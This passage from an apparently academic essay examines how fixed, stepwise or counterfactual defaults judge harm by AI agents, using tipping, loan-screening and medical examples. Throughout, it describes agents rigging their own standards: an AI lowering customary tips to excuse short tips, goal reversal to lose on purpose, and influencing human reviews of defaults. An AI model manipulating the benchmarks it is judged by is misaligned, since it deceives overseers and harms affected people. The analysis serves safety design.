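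A court or auditor can also assess each agent's breach separately, so that one party's fault does not reduce another's. In *The T. J. Hooper*, the barges leaked and their pumps failed, so they were unfit for a March gale that any coastal barge ought to withstand. The trial judge still held each tug and its barge jointly liable to the owners of the lost coal. In AUDITA, likewise, neither the findings of breach nor the measure of responsibility depends on whether another agent behaved worse.

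### Prescriptive defaults and joint causes

When two causes would each have been enough for a harm, a prescriptive default makes little difference by itself. Under Beckers and colleagues' definition, neither flag on the loan application met condition H2, even though the applicant was due approval. No value of the default d can change this, because d doesn't affect what caused what.

Under the normality ordering, prescriptive norms do affect the verdict, but they don't always help. When the guidelines required the second system's flag, that system's compliance exonerated the system that had broken the rules.

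AUDITA avoids both results by adding a rule for joint causes. It uses Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, which is 1/2 for each of the two systems. It then uses the systems' duties to determine culpability. If the first system broke the guidelines and the second followed them, both were involved in the rejection but only the first is culpable.

AUDITA identifies who was involved before it identifies who did wrong, so another agent's conduct, good or bad, cannot remove an agent from the list of causes. Adding more sufficient causes does not let an agent escape culpability either, because an agent that has breached a duty is culpable if its responsibility is above zero. If 100 systems each wrongly flagged the application, all 100 would be culpable.

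## Would defaults fixed in advance resist these moves?

People can keep arguing about what waiters ought to get, and an AI may supply some of the arguments. Fixing a default settles the question before the AI starts work. The developer of the payment system could set the default utility d at 0.2 on the first day and judge every later tip by that number, whatever other diners did. Or the developer could fix a rule, such as "what the waiter would have received without the AI". These options lead to very different judgments of the same conduct.

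### Four fixed defaults

In the tipping example, custom fell from 20 per cent to 10 over eleven $100 bills, and the AI always left one point less than custom. There are four obvious standards for judging its tips:

- a constant d of 0.2
- the state of the world at the start, which here means the custom on the AI's first day
- what would happen on each bill if the AI did nothing
- the custom that would have held if the AI had never paid a bill.

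The table gives the total harm that each standard registers. Doing nothing has two rows because it could mean two things.

| Default | If the AI caused the whole fall | If the AI caused none of it |
|---|---|---|
| Constant d of 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Custom on the first day | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Doing nothing, meaning no tip | 0 | 0 |
| Doing nothing, meaning the user pays this bill | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Custom without the AI | 0.66 | 0.11 |

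The constant default and the custom on the first day are the same only because custom was 20 per cent that day. They can differ if the developer replaces the AI and the auditor treats the new version as a new start. If a new version takes over after five bills, when custom is 15 per cent, the total under the first-day default drops from 0.66 to 0.36. With a new version for every bill, it drops to 0.11, the same as with no fixed default.

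If doing nothing means leaving no tip, any tip counts as an improvement and the AI can never count as doing harm. If it means handing the bill to the user, who tips whatever is customary that day, the baseline falls whenever the customary tip does. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a related baseline that Kosoy proposed in 2021, the expected performance of an agent that always delegates to a human. An AI that had always handed over the bill would never have influenced custom, so this baseline gives the same results as using the custom that would have existed without the AI.

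Only the custom that would exist without the AI distinguishes a fall the AI caused from one that would have happened anyway. If the AI caused half of the fall, the registered harm is 0.385. Nobody can observe this custom, though an auditor could estimate it from towns where the AI pays no bills. The estimate would get worse as people travelled between towns and copied each other.

The starting state and inaction can also give different results as defaults in much more serious cases. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, five hospital patients will die unless each gets a different organ, and the hospital could save them by killing Billy, a healthy passer-by. Beckers and colleagues take the default to be that everyone continues in their current state of health, and conclude that killing Billy harms him while leaving him alone harms nobody.

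This works only if the default for the patients is death, which is where their illnesses are heading. At the start they are ill but alive, each with a utility of, say, 0.3. If that is the default, letting them die harms each of them by 0.3, for a total of 1.5. Killing Billy harms him by 1, so a hospital that wanted to minimise harm would kill him.

### Defaults that an agent cannot rig

In the example of the reimbursed theft, Richens and colleagues object to a default that would have to grow with the sum K that the thief took. Their own method takes stealing nothing as the default action and measures only the direct harm, which is K. The thief cannot change that default by stealing more. Beckers and colleagues reply that calling a reimbursed theft harmful confuses harm with blame. Even if they are right, a default that changes with the agent's choices is a poor standard for judging those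 choices.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines this kind of independence precisely. The paper studies agents that learn their reward function while already pursuing it. In its main example, a child who is unsure whether to become a banker or a doctor asks one parent and adopts the answer. The child gets a reward of 10 for becoming a banker if the answer is "banker", but only 1 for becoming a doctor if the answer is "doctor".

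If a child knows that their mother will say "banker" and their father "doctor", asking one of them which career to choose is not really learning, because the child picks the career by picking the parent. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process riggable. A process is unriggable if nothing the agent does can change the reward function it should expect to end up with.

A process is uninfluenceable if the result depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not alter. This is the case if the parents are certain to agree, since asking either of them only reveals what was already settled. We can state the same condition for a default utility:

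P(d | history) = Σ P(d | environment) × P(environment | history),

where the sum runs over all possible environments. What the agent has done and seen can be evidence about which environment it is in, and so about d, but it has no other effect on d.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still be manipulated. In one of the paper's examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black at chess, and the agent's goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the goal, so that it aims for its own side to lose. Either way, it is equally likely to end up wanting White or Black to win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will reverse the goal, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

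An AI could do something similar with defaults. Suppose its next bill is equally likely to be $200 or $50, and the default tip is 20 per cent on the large bill and 10 per cent on the small one. If the AI can swap the two percentages, the average tip it has to leave to avoid a penalty falls from $22.50 to $15. An auditor who checked only the average default would miss the swap, because that average stays at 15 per cent.

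Another of the paper's examples fits the four defaults closely. Suppose we tell an agent to pursue the reward function that somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago. The agent cannot influence this, just as the payment system cannot influence a constant d or the custom on its first day. If we tell it to pursue whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the message itself, which is like judging the AI by current custom. If we tell it to pursue what the envelope would have contained in an hour had we never switched it on, the agent again has no influence, which is like judging the AI by the custom without it. The agent can still write its own message, but it learns nothing from doing so about what would otherwise have been there.

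Armstrong and colleagues show that this last method can make any learning process uninfluenceable. The designer chooses a reference policy and uses the result the process would have reached if the agent had followed that policy. For the payment system, the reference policy is to never pay a bill.

They also show how badly agents can behave without such a safeguard. If the child loses one point for asking the mother, whichever career the child ends up with, the child still asks her and gets 9 points instead of 1. The payment system did much the same when it accepted a penalty on one $10 tip to lower the standard for later ones.

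In a simulation where both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent learned never to ask. It stayed officially undecided and took the banker's money, scoring 4.9 points by its own count but −0.1 by the correct reward function. An AI whose default depended on what it had found out about a waiter's needs would have a similar reason to avoid learning about them.

If the AI cannot influence the default, early tips may still affect the customary tip, but the customary tip no longer affects the penalty, so the AI has no reason to lower it to excuse itself. It could still have other reasons to lower it. For example, users might be more satisfied with an AI that tips 10 per cent if their friends do the same.

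### What a fixed default costs

The most obvious drawback of a fixed default is that it goes out of date. Suppose custom rises to 25 per cent because rents have gone up, and d stays at 0.2. An AI that tips 20 per cent then counts as doing no harm, although its waiters get $5 less on each $100 bill than other waiters do. Setting the default to what the custom would be without the AI avoids this problem, provided that people would have raised their tips anyway.

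Medicine has the same difficulty. In the example of the two treatments that each save 80 per cent of patients, Beckers and colleagues set the default at being cured because such effective treatments are available. A hospital that had fixed its default before these treatments existed would probably have chosen a lower one.

A default of inaction doesn't go out of date in this way, but it can excuse neglect, because a doctor who treats nobody counts as harming nobody. Richens and colleagues avoid this by matching the default to the person's role. The default is no treatment for a bystander with no duty of care, but Treatment 1 for a doctor whose guidelines require it. On their figures, a doctor who treated nobody would then harm the 30 per cent of patients who die untreated but whom Treatment 1 would have cured. This is a better result, but someone has to decide what the doctor ought to do,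 which a default of inaction was supposed to avoid.

AI safety researchers ran into further problems when they tried to stop agents from causing side effects, meaning unnecessary changes to the environment. According to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, these methods typically penalize the agent for departing from a baseline, which is often a world where it takes no action. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) warned that a badly chosen baseline can give the agent a reason to interfere with changes it did not cause, or to offset the effects of its own actions.

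An investment example from Richens and colleagues can illustrate interference. Alice has invested $80 and will get back $100 on average, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can leave the investment alone or cancel it and return the $80. If the default is the $80 she started with, leaving the money invested has an expected harm of about $31, because the market may fall. Cancelling has none, so the assistant has a reason to cancel. If the default is to leave the investment alone, doing so has no expected harm and cancelling has an expected harm of about $51.

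Offsetting is a problem when the baseline is a world without the agent and any departure from it counts against the agent. A medical AI that saved a dying patient would then incur a penalty for the patient's survival, and could reduce the penalty by letting the patient die later.

A measure of harm does not have quite this problem, because it counts only losses. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) likewise penalises only negative effects. But an AI can still offset a later harm with an earlier benefit. If it saves a patient and later kills the same patient through carelessness, the patient is no worse off than in a world without the AI, so the measure records no harm.

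One solution is to compare each action with doing nothing at that moment, taking everything the agent has already done as given. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* adopts this stepwise baseline, which avoids penalising the same action repeatedly and never penalises inaction. The careless killing now counts in full, because the patient would have lived if the agent had done nothing at that moment.

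The same feature can hide drift. At each bill, the auditor takes the AI's earlier effect on custom as given, so the total harm in the tipping example is 0.11. The auditor can do better by counting how each tip affects later tips. Suppose there are ten bills in each round, the AI pays three of them, and people copy custom. If the AI tips $10 instead of $20 for one round, waiters lose $30 immediately and custom falls to 17 per cent. If the AI matches custom from then on, the seven human diners leave $21 less in every later round, so after two more rounds the loss through custom exceeds the initial $30. A stepwise comparison that included these losses would capture most of the drift, but the auditor would have to predict how far people will copy the AI.

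*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* noted another limit of the stepwise baseline. The agent is not penalized for side effects that would also have occurred if it had done nothing, and for some agents doing nothing is itself dangerous. "Following the road" would be a better default for a car, but designers cannot easily define such defaults for every task.

Later researchers have mostly changed how they measure and weigh side effects. Attainable utility preservation, for example, penalises an agent for actions that greatly change its ability to achieve various other goals. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends this method to other ways of scoring an action. It also adjusts the weight of the penalty while the agent is running, with formal guarantees about how often the agent exceeds its limits. These improvements don't settle what the agent's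 conduct should be compared with.

### Choosing the context

A default can be fixed in advance and still differ from one situation to another. Beckers and colleagues treat the default utility as dependent on context, as their example of American and European tipping requires. Suppose a developer fixes the default d at 0.2 for meals at a table and 0 for takeaway food. An AI could then choose which default applies without changing either value. If it orders takeaway for a user who then sits down at a table, it can leave no tip and register a harm of 0 instead of 0.2.

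In a causal model, an AI should not be able to influence the context that sets the default, because the context consists of facts that nothing in the model affects. But an auditor who judges one act at a time, such as a single bill, treats everything that happened earlier as context, including the order that the AI placed and the custom that its previous tips lowered. The AI's earlier acts can therefore shift the default, even though the act being judged cannot.

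A contract can have the same weakness. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes pricing the side effects of an AI agent's actions much as an insurer would. Its contract fixes a safe default for each action in advance, so the operator cannot see the price and then pick the default that makes it lowest. This sensible rule prevents the hospital from choosing a convenient comparison after a patient has died.

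But the default at each step can depend on the history up to that step, which would ordinarily include the agent's own earlier actions. An agent could therefore choose actions that lead to a lenient default. The scheme also counts only effects on things that the contract lists, such as financial ledgers, legal commitments and messages to third parties. If the contract didn't list tipping customs, an agent could lower the customary tip without it counting against the agent.

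Human judges may be open to a similar influence. Beckers and colleagues cite experiments by Rigoli and others in which people chose differently between identical gambles depending on whether rewards in that setting were generally low or high. The participants knew the setting did not affect their chances. Rigoli and colleagues think the setting changed how much people valued each outcome, while Beckers and colleagues suggest that it may have changed their default. If the second explanation is right, an AI might lower a person's default just by describing a situation as one where people usually get little.

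An auditor can reduce the problem by using the context that would have held without the agent's influence. The takeaway default applies if the user asked for takeaway, but the table default applies if the user wanted a table and the AI ordered takeaway to avoid the tip. This extends the hypothetical envelope method from the value of d to the choice between values, and it requires the auditor to find out why the context changed.

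### Many systems, each compared with a world without it

The custom without the AI works well for one large system but poorly for many small ones. Suppose 100 AI systems each pay one per cent of a country's restaurant bills, and all of them tip one point less than custom. Together they lower the custom by one point per round, as in the original example. If each system pays one bill per round, then over eleven rounds it leaves $66 less in total than it would have under the original custom, a harm of 0.66.

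An auditor now compares each system with a world that lacks only that system, where its users pay their own bills and tip at the going rate. The other 99 systems still lower custom by 0.99 points per round. The auditor therefore attributes a harm of about 0.12 to each system instead of 0.66, barely more than the 0.11 found by comparing it with current custom. Across all 100 systems, the auditor accounts for only 11.55 of the 66 that the waiters lose.

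This resembles the loan application that two screening systems flagged, where removing either flag alone changed nothing. The remedy is similar too. If the auditor compares a world with all the systems to a world with none of them, each system registers 0.66.

The group comparison has problems of its own. As AI systems take over more activity, it becomes harder to know what would happen without them, and after twenty years any estimate might be mostly guesswork. The comparison also counts harm against a system that arrived after the custom had fallen to 10 per cent and matched it. That system would register a harm of 0.10 on every bill, although it had no part in the fall. This seems harsh if the developer has to pay compensation. It is easier to defend as a training rule, because we may want a new system to tip properly regardless of who lowered the custom.

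A constant d avoids collective drift more simply, because it doesn't depend on what any of the systems do. Its weakness is that someone eventually has to change it.

### Letting people revise the default

The natural way to keep a fixed default up to date is to have people review it on a schedule, say every five years. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process which humans can modify while the agent is running "will almost certainly be riggable". The agent may be able to influence the people or the evidence they use.

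Fixing d in advance removes the incentive to tip short that an AI had when its penalty followed current custom, but a review that simply resets d to custom restores it. Suppose that d is fixed at 20 per cent until such a review. If people copy custom, an AI with a large share of bills can profit from tipping short just before the review, because it incurs one penalty and then faces a lower standard until the next review.

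Reviews can still be better than continuous adjustment. If people eventually drift back to their own idea of a fair tip, only tips shortly before a review can affect that review, so auditors know when to look. The reviewers can also rely on evidence that the AI has little power over, such as waiters' rents and wages.

They could also treat rises and falls differently. If d rises automatically with custom but falls only for a specific reason, such as higher wages, the AI gains nothing by making low tips common. A 20 per cent tip would also count as a harm once custom had reached 25 per cent. But a brief fashion for generous tipping could leave diners with a high default for years.

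A revised default could also apply only to systems that start work after the review. The current AI would then gain nothing by influencing the review. Its developer still might, because the next version would start with a lower standard, so training that favoured the developer's long-run results could also favour influencing the review. Armstrong and colleagues leave open whether there are "almost unriggable" processes that people could specify and modify more easily. The closest practical equivalent may be a default that people revise at set times, using evidence that the AI mostly cannot influence.

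### Causation without defaults

Even a perfectly fixed default solves only part of the problem, because an AI can also escape a verdict without changing any norm. With d fixed, each of the two screening systems still has a harm of 0, and with the normality ordering fixed, a vandal still looks like more of a cause than the AI whose message provoked him.

A fixed default action has a similar limit. In another example from Richens and colleagues, a soldier is drowning and his officer has a duty to save him if possible. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier dies.

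If attempting a rescue is the default action, the harm attributed to the officer is 0, because the soldier would have died anyway. Richens and colleagues think this is right, and for this officer it probably is. But the calculation would be the same if the officer had arranged for the sharpshooters to be there. The auditor would have to judge the whole plan to catch that, using a default in which the officer doesn't arrange for the sharpshooters.

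A more radical response, which Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer defend in *Cause without Default* (2017), is to take norms out of causation altogether. They argue that many examples seem to require defaults only because the causal models are poorly built. They attribute the experimental evidence to a general feature of human thinking, that norms affect which alternatives come to mind most easily. On this view, the pen experiment is evidence about people's attention, not about what causation is.

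Beckers and colleagues' definition of harm already uses causation without defaults, so it shows which excuses an agent would lose without them. A short tip remains a cause of the waiter's missed rent however common short tips become. An AI that wrongly deletes a customer's files just before a routine clean-up is also a cause of the loss, although it would not have counted as one under the normality ordering. But neither of the two screening systems counts as a cause individually, because that result never depended on an ordering.

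The main argument for keeping defaults is that some cases have the same causal structure but seem to call for different verdicts. Beckers and colleagues give the example of an officer who can order two soldiers to shoot someone. One soldier is loyal, but the other is an enemy spy who will do the opposite of what the officer orders, so the victim dies either way. If the officer gives the order, most of us would say he caused the death. If he doesn't give it and the spy shoots, it seems much less plausible that the officer caused the death.

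A more detailed model, with a variable for whether each soldier shoots, does not separate the two cases. If the officer gives the order, we can hold fixed the fact that the spy did not shoot and remove the order. Nobody shoots, so the order was a cause. If the officer gives no order, we can hold fixed the fact that the loyal soldier did not shoot and add the order. Again nobody shoots, so withholding the order was a cause too. Beckers and colleagues mention that one could appeal to the difference between ordering a shooting and not ordering one, but they set the question aside as a problem for theories of causation in general.

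Someone who rejects defaults could accept that the officer caused the death in both cases but say that he deserves blame in only one. This view is consistent, and it would also explain why nobody blames every neighbour for failing to water the flowers. But assigning blame still requires a standard for what officers and neighbours should do, and an agent that could influence that standard would have the same reason to do so as before.
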